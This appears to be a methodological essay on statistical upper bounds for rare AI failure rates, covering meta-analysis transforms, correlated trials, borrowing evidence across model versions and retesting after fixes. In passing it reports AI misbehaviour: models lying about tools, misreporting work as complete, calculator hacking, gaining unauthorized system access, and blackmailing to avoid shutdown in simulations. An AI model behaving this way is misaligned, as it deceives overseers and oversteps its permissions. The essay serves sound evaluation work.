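Most software pools rates in two steps, described in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* (Lin and Xu, 2020). It first transforms each study's proportion to a scale on which estimates are closer to normally distributed. It then averages the transformed values and converts the average back to a proportion.

Analysts often pool rates on the logit, or log odds, scale. The logit of a zero rate is minus infinity, so the software adds the usual correction of 0.5 to the counts of events and non-events. Each evaluation then has 0.5 events and 250.5 non-events, which gives a logit of ln(0.5/250.5) = −6.217 with a variance of 1/0.5 + 1/250.5 = 2.004. Averaging forty identical logits leaves the value unchanged and divides the variance by forty, so the standard error is 0.224. The two-sided 95 percent interval runs from −6.655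 to −5.778, which corresponds to rates of 0.13 to 0.31 percent.

This whole interval lies above the exact bound of 0.03 percent. If the rate were 0.13 percent, the interval's lower limit, all forty evaluations would be clean only about once in 386,000 attempts. The error arises because the correction adds half an event to each of the forty evaluations, for a total of 20 events that never happened. The result also depends on how the evaluators divided their trials. Splitting the same 10,000 trials into 400 clean evaluations of 25 would give a pooled rate of 1.9 percent, while one clean evaluation of all 10,000 would give 0.005 percent.

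More evaluations would not help. Hanada and Sugimoto (2025), in *Random-Effects Meta-Analysis via Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, prove that if small studies give biased estimates, pooling more of them narrows the interval around the wrong value without removing the bias. In their simulations with event counts, DerSimonian–Laird intervals contained the true value less often as the number of studies rose from 5 to 50.

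Other scales produce bounds that are too low. The arcsine of the square root of a proportion is defined at zero, and its variance is about 1/(4n) for n trials. Pooling forty zeros gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.005, so the one-sided upper bound is sin²(1.645 × 0.005), or 0.0068 percent. A model with that rate would pass all 10,000 trials about half the time, instead of the 5 percent that a 95 percent bound requires. The Freeman–Tukey double arcsine, a popular variant, gives a closer bound, but it is also too low.

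| Method | One-sided 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean pool at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, 0.5 added | 0.29% | 3 in 10 trillion |
| Exact | 0.030% | 5% |
| Freeman–Tukey double arcsine | 0.022% | 11% |
| Arcsine | 0.0068% | 51% |

### The Freeman–Tukey problem

The double arcsine has a worse fault, which appears when the evaluations differ in size. For a events in N trials, the transformed value is

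θ = ½ [arcsin √(a/(N + 1)) + arcsin √((a + 1)/(N + 1))]

Freeman and Tukey devised the double arcsine transformation in 1950 for a single proportion. Converting the pooled transformed value, θ, back into a proportion requires a sample size N, but a pooled result has no single N. Analysts usually use the harmonic mean of the studies' sample sizes, which small studies lower sharply.

In *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis*, Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019) pooled five surveys of hepatitis C infection in Nepal, which ranged from 29 people to more than 200,000. Under a common-effect model, the double arcsine gave 0.00 infections per 1,000 people, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00, although every survey had found cases. Three other methods gave between 1.94 and 1.96. The back-transformation used the harmonic mean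 of the sample sizes, 85, as N. With that N, a survey with no cases has a θ of 0.054, but the pooled θ was 0.044. No proportion corresponds to a θ below 0.054, so the software returned zero.

A pool of AI evaluations could easily be this lopsided, for example if it combined one huge automated test with many small red-team campaigns. The software might then report a rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty, even though testers had seen failures.

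In *The Freeman–Tukey double arcsine transformation for the meta-analysis of proportions*, Doi and Xu (2021) defended the method and called the recent criticisms seriously misleading. One proposed remedy is a better choice of N, but Röver and Friede (2022) reply in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis* that no choice can solve the problem, because the original transformation already puts studies of different sizes on different scales. In the Nepal data, one survey found 32 cases among 16,557 people (0.193 percent) and another found 1 among 676 (0.148 percent). The second survey has the lower proportion but the higher transformed value θ, 0.0464 against 0.0443. Röver and Friede also construct an example in which four studies each observe exactly 10 percent but the pooled interval excludes that value. These examples are hard to answer because an average of values on different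 scales has no clear meaning.

The method remains in use. *Cardiovascular Events After Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy* (2024), a meta-analysis of heart problems after a cancer treatment, describes it as the preferred method for pooling proportions. The paper also notes the concern about unequal sample sizes and checks its results with a logistic mixed model. Schwarzer and colleagues recommend such models. With forty zeros, however, the fit keeps improving as the model's average log odds fall toward minus infinity, so there is no finite estimate from which to calculate a standard error.

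### The beta-binomial bound

When all forty evaluations report zero, the beta-binomial model can give a bound if the evaluator supplies a value for ρ, the correlation between trials in the same evaluation. The bound is on μ, the mean of the beta distribution of rates, which is the average rate across all the evaluations that might have been run.

Let s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is the sum of the beta distribution's two parameters. The first trial in an evaluation fails with probability μ. After j clean trials, the probability that the next one fails is only μs/(s + j), because each clean trial makes it likelier that this evaluation has a low rate. The chance that all m trials are clean is therefore the product

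(1 − μ) × (1 − μs/(s + 1)) × … × (1 − μs/(s + m − 1))

The probability that all forty evaluations are clean is 5 percent when each is clean with probability 0.05^(1/40), or 92.8 percent. The upper bound is the value of μ at which the product equals 0.928.

When μ is small, an evaluation of m trials provides about as much evidence as 1 + s/(s + 1) + … + s/(s + m − 1) independent trials. With ρ = 0.1, s is 9 and the sum over 250 trials is 30.7. The forty evaluations together are equivalent to about 1,230 independent trials, which gives a bound of 0.24 percent. The last column below comes from a common shortcut, which the next part explains.

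| ρ | Beta-binomial upper bound | Independent trials with the same bound | Upper bound by design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 0.001 | 0.034% | 8,900 | 0.037% |
| 0.01 | 0.060% | 5,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 1,230 | 0.77% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 243 | 3.7% |
| Approaching 1 | 7.2% | 40 | 7.2% |

With ρ = 0.5, forty evaluations with no failures bound the average failure rate about as tightly as one evaluation with 250 independent trials. As ρ approaches 1, either every trial in an evaluation fails or none does, so running 250 trials provides no more evidence than running one, and the bound depends only on the number of evaluations.

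For a rare behavior, ρ is close to the probability that one trial fails given that another trial in the same evaluation has failed. (The exact probability is ρ + μ(1 − ρ).) An evaluator who assumes a ρ of 0.1 therefore expects that if one trial fails, about a tenth of the other trials in that evaluation will fail too.

### The design-effect shortcut

Survey statisticians have a quicker way to allow for correlated observations, the *design effect*, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. It is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate, about 1 + (m − 1)ρ for equal clusters of m observations, as in the beta-binomial model. The evaluator can divide the number of trials by the design effect to get an effective sample size, then use that in the exact formula for zero events. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026)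 applies the design effect to data from language models.

With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.1 = 25.9. Dividing the 10,000 trials by 25.9 gives an effective sample size of 386 and a bound of 0.77 percent, more than three times the beta-binomial figure. The two methods agree when ρ is 0 and when it approaches 1, but differ in between.

They differ because the design effect describes variance. An evaluation with 25 failures adds far more to the variance of the total count than an evaluation with one failure, but either means the pool no longer has zero failures. Clustering therefore inflates the variance by more than it weakens the evidence from zeros. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that under the design-effect shortcut, the effective sample size of a cluster can never exceed 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.1, an evaluation counts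 as at most ten independent trials, however many are run. Under the beta-binomial model, 250 trials without a failure count as 31 independent ones and 2,500 count as 51, so extra trials still help, though not much.

Kaur recommends the beta-binomial for reported bounds and advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials and the design effect is only an approximation based on variance. But the beta-binomial bound assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution. If instead 92.8 percent of possible evaluations had a rate of exactly zero and the other 7.2 percent had a rate of 10.7 percent, the correlation would still be 0.1 and the average rate would be 0.77 percent. Forty evaluations chosen at random from this population would all have a rate of zero 5 percent of the time, so the upper bound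 has to be at least 0.77 percent, about the same as the effective-sample-size shortcut gives.

A population like this is plausible for AI models. A dangerous behavior might need a particular trigger, such as access to a certain tool, that only a few evaluations include. So an evaluator who assumes a ρ of 0.1 can defend a bound of either 0.24 or 0.77 percent, depending on the assumed shape of the distribution.

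### Why zeros can't reveal heterogeneity

When some evaluations record failures, the analyst can estimate ρ from how those failures are distributed. The more they cluster in a few evaluations, the higher the estimate. Forty zeros can't be used this way, because they are consistent both with a failure rate of zero in every evaluation and with a mixture in which a few evaluations have high rates but, by chance, none of those were among the forty.

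If the average rate is one in 1,000, all forty evaluations would come back clean once in 22,000 times with independent trials, 29 percent of the time with a ρ of 0.1, and 96 percent of the time as ρ approaches 1. At any average rate above zero, more clustering (a higher ρ) makes a clean pool more likely, so the zeros are never evidence against a high ρ.

Standard tests cannot detect heterogeneity here, and their output can be mistaken for evidence that there is none. After the 0.5 correction, all forty evaluations have the same logit, so the heterogeneity statistic Q is exactly zero, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Q would be zero for any forty evaluations of equal size that recorded no events, however much their underlying rates differed.

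Analysts often choose their model based on the data. Warren and colleagues examined 166 medical reviews of adverse events, of which 69 gave a reason for choosing a fixed-effect or random-effects model. In 46 of those 69, the reason was heterogeneity or variation between studies. An evaluator who followed this practice when every evaluation reported zero would see no variation, so they would always choose the common-rate model and report the lowest bound in the table, 0.03 percent.

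Under Kaur's template for reporting red-team results, evaluators give an estimate of ρ from the run or, failing that, an upper bound on it. A run with no events can't provide either, so evaluators have to take the upper bound from another source.

### Evidence about ρ from other data

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the correlation between repeated attempts by running AI agents up to 64 times on each question from two benchmarks. On GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and the difficulty. On FRAMES, which tests retrieving facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when a model rated the same item ten times. Those ten ratings provided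 as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

If the GAIA correlations applied to the forty evaluations, the beta-binomial bound would lie between 0.65 and 2.8 percent. These correlations probably overstate the clustering in most test suites, because 64 attempts at one question are more alike than 250 different prompts. They also come from tasks on which success is fairly common. The lowest, 0.30, was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where it succeeded 6.6 percent of the time. This is a reason to doubt that correlations measured on common outcomes apply to rare ones, though one result doesn't establish a trend.

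These measurements are more relevant to evaluations that repeat a few prompts many times. Kaur discusses an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts it found a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. For one of those four, about half of the sampled responses were more harmful, so another response to that prompt would be about as likely to fail as not. The other 324 prompts produced no failures. Treating the 1,640 responses as independent trials would therefore have been a serious mistake.

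A more direct approach is to measure ρ for a milder failure that does occur in the same forty evaluations, such as giving prohibited but harmless advice, and use that value for the dangerous behavior. This makes the assumption about ρ explicit and bases it on the same prompts and judges. But the dangerous behavior may cluster more than the mild one, particularly if it requires an unusual trigger.

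Evaluators can also make ρ matter less by spreading the same number of trials across more evaluations. If the 10,000 trials came from 400 evaluations of 25 trials each, the bound would be 0.061 percent instead of 0.24 at a ρ of 0.1, and 0.75 percent instead of 7.2 as ρ approaches 1. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about measuring accuracy. In their example with 400 runs, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than testing ten tasks forty times each. This approach helps only if the new evaluations really differ from one another, so splitting each existing evaluation into ten parts would gain nothing.

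### What a single event would change

If one of the 10,000 trials had failed and ρ stayed the same, the bound would rise by less than one might expect, and the rise would be even smaller if ρ were high.

| ρ | Upper bound with no events | Upper bound with one event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 0.047% |
| 0.01 | 0.060% | 0.084% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 1.4% |

This failure also provides the first evidence about ρ. If failures came in clusters, the evaluation with one failure would probably have had several, but its other 249 trials had no failures. Using the best-fitting average rate for each value of ρ, a single isolated failure is about 3.5 times as likely when ρ is 0 as when it is 0.1, and six times as likely as when it is 0.5.

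That evidence is weak, but software that estimates ρ by finding the best fit will still estimate it as zero, which gives a bound of 0.047 percent. If an evaluator cautiously assumed a ρ of 0.1 for the clean pool, then let the software estimate it after a failure, the model's dangerous behavior would lower the bound from 0.24 to 0.047 percent. Mathes and colleagues describe the beta-binomial as a true random-effects model that will never collapse to a common-effect one, but with an isolated event the best fit is a single rate shared by all the evaluations.

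Two failures would reveal more about clustering than one. If trials were independent, the second failure would occur in the same evaluation as the first only about one time in forty, so two failures in the same evaluation would be good evidence of clustering. After a single failure, the evaluators can get similar information by running more trials in that evaluation. If about 25 of another 250 trials fail, they have found one of the high-rate evaluations that a ρ of 0.1 implies and learned what triggers the failures.

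Once a pool contains several events, analysts can fit a random-effects model. According to Hanada and Sugimoto, such models tend to underestimate the variance between studies when there are few of them, which makes the intervals too narrow. They propose applying a Bartlett correction to a logistic mixed model. An interval normally contains every average rate for which a test statistic stays below a cutoff. The correction, which is larger when there are fewer studies, divides that statistic by a number slightly above 1, so more rates stay below the cutoff and the interval widens.

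In 10,000 simulated meta-analyses for each setting, the corrected intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, with as few as five studies. The uncorrected intervals contained it too rarely when there were few studies. Hanada and Sugimoto also reanalyzed seven studies of physical distancing and coronavirus infection, six of which had no infections in the distanced group. The corrected interval for the odds ratio ran from almost zero to 0.996, compared with 0.03 to 0.80 under the standard method with continuity corrections.

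The correction would not help with the forty clean evaluations. With no events in the pool, the corrected model still has no finite estimate to build an interval around, however many evaluations are pooled. By contrast, the simulated binomial data had a typical event rate of about 12 percent, so they included many events even when there were few studies.

### The average rate and the worst context

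The 0.03 percent figure is still a valid upper bound on the average rate when rates vary. In *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, Mattner and Tasto (2014) proved that the usual upper bound holds for the average probability across independent trials, even if every trial has a different probability of an event. When no events occur, the bound holds because, among all sets of trials with the same average rate, a clean result is most likely when the rates are all equal. Unequal rates make a clean result less likely, so it is at least as strong evidence of a low average.

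*Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) extended the result to every confidence level and showed that, among bounds that never fall as the number of events rises, no tighter one is valid in general. The lower limit is slightly less robust to varying rates. With one event in 10,000 trials, Mattner and Tasto show that it must drop from the usual one-sided value of 0.000513 percent to 0.0005 percent, a negligible change in practice.

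So the bound of 0.03 percent holds despite heterogeneity, as long as it refers to the average failure rate over the trials the evaluators ran. The beta-binomial figures are higher because they refer to the average over all the evaluations they might have run. Suppose 5 percent of possible evaluations would make the model fail every time and the rest would never make it fail. A random sample of forty would include none of the failing evaluations 13 percent of the time. The average failure rate in that sample would then be zero, even though the average over all possible evaluations is 5 percent.

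Developers usually care about the second average, because they want to know about situations they didn't test. Evaluators who report 0.03 percent as the model's general failure rate are assuming that ρ is close to zero, whether or not they state it in the report.

Neither average limits the failure rate in the worst context. Suppose 39 of the evaluations have a rate of zero and one has a rate of 1.19 percent. That one would still show no failures in its 250 trials 5 percent of the time, so the upper bound on the highest rate among the forty is 1.19 percent, the same as from a single clean evaluation. The bound for a single prompt is even higher. If every trial used a different prompt, each prompt was tested only once, and the upper bound on the riskiest prompt's rate is 95 percent.

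If the tests resemble ordinary users' requests, the average is the right quantity for estimating how many failures those users will meet. It can understate the risk from an attacker, who will look for the worst prompt and use it repeatedly. For prompts and situations that none of the forty evaluations included, the counts alone set no upper bound below 100 percent on the failure rate.

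## Do tests of earlier versions count as evidence about a new model?

The calculations so far assumed that every evaluation tested the same model, but developers replace models too quickly to collect many trials on any one of them. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within about seven months. When a new version is ready, evaluators may have thousands of clean trials on its predecessors and only a few hundred on the new version.

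Statisticians use the term *borrowing* for counting such earlier evidence toward a new case, usually at a discount. With 10,000 clean trials on old versions and 500 on the new one, the upper bound on the behavior's rate ranges from 0.6 percent if the old trials are ignored to 0.03 percent if they count in full. The clean results can't be used to determine the right discount.

### Pocock's conditions

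Medical researchers borrow when a new study has too few control patients, by adding controls from an earlier one. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for doing this:

- The earlier controls received the same precisely defined standard treatment as the new ones.
- They took part in a recent study with the same entry requirements.
- The investigators judged the results of treatment in the same way.
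- The two groups are similar in the patient characteristics that matter.
- The same organization ran both studies, with largely the same investigators.
- Nothing else suggests that the results should differ.

An AI developer can satisfy the middle four conditions by having the same team run the same prompts, tools and scoring rule on both versions. The condition about treatment fails because the old and new models are different treatments. Borrowing across versions is like crediting a modified drug with the original's safety record, which is riskier than reusing data from patients who took the same placebo. The final condition is also doubtful, since developers release a new version expecting it to behave differently.

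### The power prior

Pocock's conditions give a yes-or-no answer. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed a graded alternative in 2000, the *power prior*. The analyst raises the probability of the old data to a power a, between 0 and 1, before combining it with the new data. For 10,000 clean trials on old versions and 500 on the new one, each trial being one prompt tried once, the combined expression is

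(1 − p)^(10,000a) × (1 − p)^500 = (1 − p)^(500 + 10,000a)

So each old trial counts as a fraction a of a new one. (A full Bayesian analysis also needs a prior for p. A flat one, which treats all rates as equally plausible, adds the equivalent of one more clean trial.)

| Weight on old trials | Equivalent clean trials | 95% upper bound | Largest increase in the rate allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
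| 0 | 500 | 0.60% | No limit |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 20-fold |
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 0.12% | Fivefold |
| 0.5 | 5,500 | 0.054% | Twofold |
| 1 | 10,500 | 0.029% | None |

The last column restates the weight as a limit on how much the rate has risen between versions. Suppose evaluators are sure that the new model's rate is at most k times the old one. If the new rate is p, the old rate is at least p/k, so the chance that neither set of trials shows the behavior is at most (1 − p/k)^10,000 × (1 − p)^500. For rare behaviors, this is almost exactly the expression above with a = 1/k. Evaluators who choose a weight of 0.2 can therefore defend the 0.12 percent bound if they can defend the claim that the rate has risen no more than fivefold.

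If they can't defend any such limit, they have to go back to 0.60 percent. A new model with a rate of 0.12 percent would have a 55 percent chance of passing its own 500 trials, however well its predecessors behaved.

### Why the zeros can't set the weight

Some statistical methods give old results less weight when the new ones disagree with them. In a *commensurate prior*, which Brian Hobbs and colleagues introduced in 2011, the log odds of the behavior in the new model follow a normal distribution centered on the log odds in the old model, and the analyst estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. With a standard deviation of 1, the two rates differ by less than a factor of 2.7 about two thirds of the time. Assuming a flat prior for the old rate, the bound in the example is about 0.05 percent with a standard deviation of 1 and about 0.08 percent with a standard deviation of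 2.

To estimate the spread, the analyst needs to know how far apart the rates are. When neither version shows the behavior in testing, the results, like those of any double-zero study, give very little information about the ratio of the rates. If both versions have a rate of one in 100,000, both sets of trials will be clean 90 percent of the time. If the new version's rate is instead one in 2,000, fifty times higher, both will still be clean 70 percent of the time.

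Estimating the power prior's weight from the data is more misleading. With a flat initial prior and a weight of a, the predicted chance that the new model passes all 500 trials is (10,000a + 1)/(10,000a + 501), which is 80 percent at a weight of 0.2 and 95 percent at full weight. Software that maximizes the fit will always choose full weight after a clean test, even though the fit is hardly better than at 0.2. The fit is very poor only at zero weight, where the chance is 0.2 percent, because a flat prior with no old data predicts an average failure rate of 50 percent, which no evaluator believed.

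The *robust meta-analytic-predictive prior*, which Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed in 2014, guards against relying too heavily on earlier data. The analyst fits a random-effects model to several earlier studies, uses it to predict the range of rates in a new one, and mixes this prediction with a vague prior. The vague prior gets more weight if the new data conflict with the old.

In a simple version of the example, the prediction is what 10,000 clean trials at full weight would imply, the vague prior is flat, and each starts with a probability of 50 percent. Three failures in the 500 new trials would reduce the probability of the prediction to 5 percent, so the safeguard works when there are failures. If all 500 trials are clean, that probability rises to 99.8 percent and the bound is 0.029 percent, the same as with full borrowing. If the vague prior instead has an average rate of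 one in 1,000, a clean test raises the probability only to 59 percent and the bound is 0.14 percent, about five times as high, solely because the evaluators changed the component they had added for caution.

The method also assumes *exchangeability*, which means that, before seeing results, there is no reason to expect a higher rate from one version than from another. Versions of an AI model arrive in order, usually with growing capabilities, so the newest one always differs from the others in a known way that may affect its rate.

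### How much rates changed between OpenAI's models

Evaluators can look for a realistic limit on k by studying behaviors common enough to count. The best measurements come from the deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues, who had unreleased OpenAI models continue conversations that users had begun with earlier ones. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior: 11 for harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and 9 for misalignment and evaluation awareness, such as lying about tools or saying in private reasoning that the conversation is a test. An automated grader applied the same criteria to simulated and real replies. The real replies came from about 200,000 conversations with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

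Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories, rising in seven and falling in four. The table gives examples, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
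| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Mentioning being in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Extremism had the largest increase, between five- and sixfold. It had also risen about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. That factor is very uncertain because the higher rate corresponds to only about four cases in 200,000 conversations. In the worked example, the bound is 0.12 percent if we allow for a fivefold increase and 0.28 percent if we allow for an 18-fold increase. The allowance should not be based on a typical change, because an upper bound has to hold for the behaviors that got worse.

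In the same study, clean tests on successive versions concealed such changes. OpenAI maintains a set of "challenging prompts", taken from conversations in which models had misbehaved. On the extremism prompts, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had failure rates of 0.0 percent. Meanwhile, the production rate rose about 18-fold, fell by more than half, and rose again. Pooling the four clean results would not have revealed these changes.

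The previous version's rate was hard to improve on as a forecast. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulations would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than repeating GPT-5.2's rates would. The simulations did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The researchers explain that many rates hardly changed, and that their simulation had a fixed bias that mattered most in those categories.

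They also point out that the simulations were more accurate than a forecast that repeats the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison is biased toward the simulations, because the other forecast's error is the size of the change, and so it does worst in the categories with large changes. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be. It is fairer to credit the simulations with predicting the direction of these large changes correctly 84 percent of the time across three transitions between versions.

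Testing a new model directly can detect changes that the old model's rate can't predict. For example, the simulation anticipated a threefold increase in lying about tools. But when the rate of calculator hacking also tripled, the simulation had predicted a fall, and its estimate was too low by a factor of 21, compared with a factor of three for the old rate. Williams and colleagues estimate that their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had been perfectly realistic. New trials therefore deserve more weight than old ones only if the test environment is realistic enough.

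Rates also changed during a single model's deployment. For the median category, rates varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one deployment to the next, though the largest changes occurred between deployments. Some of the weekly variation must be chance. GPT-5.2's sample covered about seven weeks, so a behavior with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only about three times a week. OpenAI also changed its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) during deployments, which makes it hard to say what counts as "the same version". Tests from three months ago may therefore need to count for less, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

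Applying these factors to catastrophic behaviors is a large extrapolation. OpenAI does not expect the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. If the old model did not have a behavior at all, as with calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, there is also no old rate to multiply.

### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

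Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses evidence from earlier versions in its risk reports, but it justifies this in words and doesn't give the evidence a numerical weight. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) used a yes-or-no rule, like Pocock's, that listed conditions under which its analysis would also cover a later model. It found that Opus 4.1 met the conditions and that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

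Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) makes a more general argument about Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model then available only to selected customers. Anthropic reasons that its earlier models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, could not reliably hide harmful goals across heavy use. If one of them had been pursuing such goals, staff would have expected warning signs, but they saw none after deployment. Anthropic concludes that its development process tends to produce models that do not consistently pursue dangerous goals, so the next model from a similar process probably does not either.

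Anthropic gave this "continuity argument" less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, because the capability gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases. It still counted the argument as some evidence, alongside monitoring of training and direct tests of the new model. It rated the overall risk as very low but higher than before.

Reducing the weight was the right response to a larger gap, but it is hard to say how much weight was justified originally. For a claim about what a development process tends to produce, each model counts as one trial. Ten earlier models without dangerous goals, if they are exchangeable with the new one, would give an upper bound of 26 percent on the chance that the new model has such goals. Testing each model in millions of conversations makes it more certain that the model had no dangerous goals, but doesn't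 increase the number of trials. The continuity argument therefore can't support a rating of "very low" without the other evidence.

Some of that other evidence comes from experiments on the training process. Anthropic's researchers tried to train misaligned models and found that small changes to the company's usual training did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. This result adds information that a count of past models does not, because the researchers were looking for the failure. But they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's much greater capability significantly limits how far the findings apply to it.

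The continuity argument also needs a complete record of how earlier models behaved. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real outside system in January 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic didn't find the incident until August because its first search had missed the relevant set of transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic's record of the previous model was therefore incomplete when it made the April argument, though the incident doesn't refute that argument, which concerned consistent pursuit of harmful goals after deployment.

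Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that the company used only internally. Experience with earlier models is one of the report's four arguments that the new ones are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. The other three concern deliberate attempts to train misaligned models, the training of the two models themselves, and direct tests of their alignment. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which is the central objection to any argument that assumes continuity between models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

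METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Because they worked from the report alone, they could check its reasoning but not whether the earlier models' records were as clean as Anthropic believed.

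### Fixing a model and testing it again

Suppose an earlier version of a model fails 3 of 300 trials, the developer retrains it, and the new version passes all 300 trials in a second test. The second test on its own puts an upper bound of 0.99 percent on the new version's failure rate. But if the retraining changed nothing, each of the three failures was equally likely to fall in either test, so all three would fall in the first about one time in eight. The second test is therefore only modest evidence that the retraining worked.

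An evaluator who assumes the fix had no effect can pool the two tests. Three failures in 600 trials give an upper bound of 1.29 percent on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 1 percent requires 773 trials in total with no further failures, so the retrained model would have to pass 473 trials on top of the original 300. A model that had never failed would need to pass 299.

Engineers who test safety-critical software have the same problem, because they have to repair every fault they find. One proposal was to treat repaired software as completely new and make it pass the original test again. In 1997, Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed that this rule is not always conservative. Using it means disregarding the successful runs before the failure, which seems cautious, but also disregarding the failure itself.

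Repeated attempts make the final result weaker still. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 4.9 percent chance of passing all 300 trials. If retraining doesn't change that rate and the developer tests the model up to ten times, the chance of at least one clean test rises to 40 percent. The developer can then report the same 0.99 percent bound as a developer whose model passed on the first attempt. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the report includes the failed tests.

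These calculations assume that every test draws fresh situations from the same population. Developers often retest on the prompts that caused failures, which is useful for checking a specific repair but exaggerates the improvement. For example, if a model fails on a certain prompt one time in ten, and developers retest that prompt because it happened to cause a failure, the unchanged model will pass a single retry 90 percent of the time.

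The failure rate on OpenAI's challenging prompts can fall much more than the production rate. On prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate fell from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, while the production rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. For sexual content involving minors, the failure rate on the prompts fell from 8.7 percent for GPT-5.1 to 0.9 percent for GPT-5.2, while the production rate fell only from 9.4 to 7.2 per 100,000. These were general changes between versions, not necessarily repairs aimed at those prompts, but they are a reason not to treat a clean retest as a measure of how much a model has improved in use.

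Retraining may also teach a model to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30 percent chance of this, in which case the model's failure rate in other situations is still 1 percent. The model will pass the retest whether the improvement is general or narrow, so a clean result does not change the 30 percent estimate. The expected failure rate outside the test remains at least 0.3 percent, even after another 10,000 clean trials of the same kind. To learn more, evaluators need to test the model in new situations, preferably devised by people who do not know what the retraining covered.

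New test scenarios can reveal different problems. Researchers including Lynch and Hughes reported that models would blackmail a user in simulated scenarios to avoid being shut down. A year later, they described four other kinds of failure in simulations: AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabeled transcripts to influence later outcomes, and coached whistleblowers. Retesting the models on the blackmail scenarios would not have uncovered any of these failures.

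Earlier failures also affect what evaluators can borrow for the next model. If a developer retrains and retests until a version passes, and keeps only the final results, every released version will have a clean record. The 10,000 clean trials in the worked example could come from 20 versions, each passing its last test of 500 trials after failing several others. Borrowing those trials at full weight would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03 percent, even though the process regularly produces models that fail. If the record included the failed tests, evaluators could estimate how often a newly trained version fails before anyone repairs it, which is the rate they need for the next, untested version.

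## Can results from different labs be added together?

Several organizations test AI models for the same dangerous behaviors, but their counts can be meaningfully added together only if they define events and trials the same way. In two sets of cybersecurity tests from 2026, the rate of unauthorized activity against real organizations was about 4,900 times higher in one set than in the other, so the combined rate doesn't describe either set.

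### What has to match

Before adding counts, an analyst needs to check the definition of the behavior, the trial unit, the test distribution, the scoring rule, how hard testers tried to elicit the behavior, and the safeguards in place.

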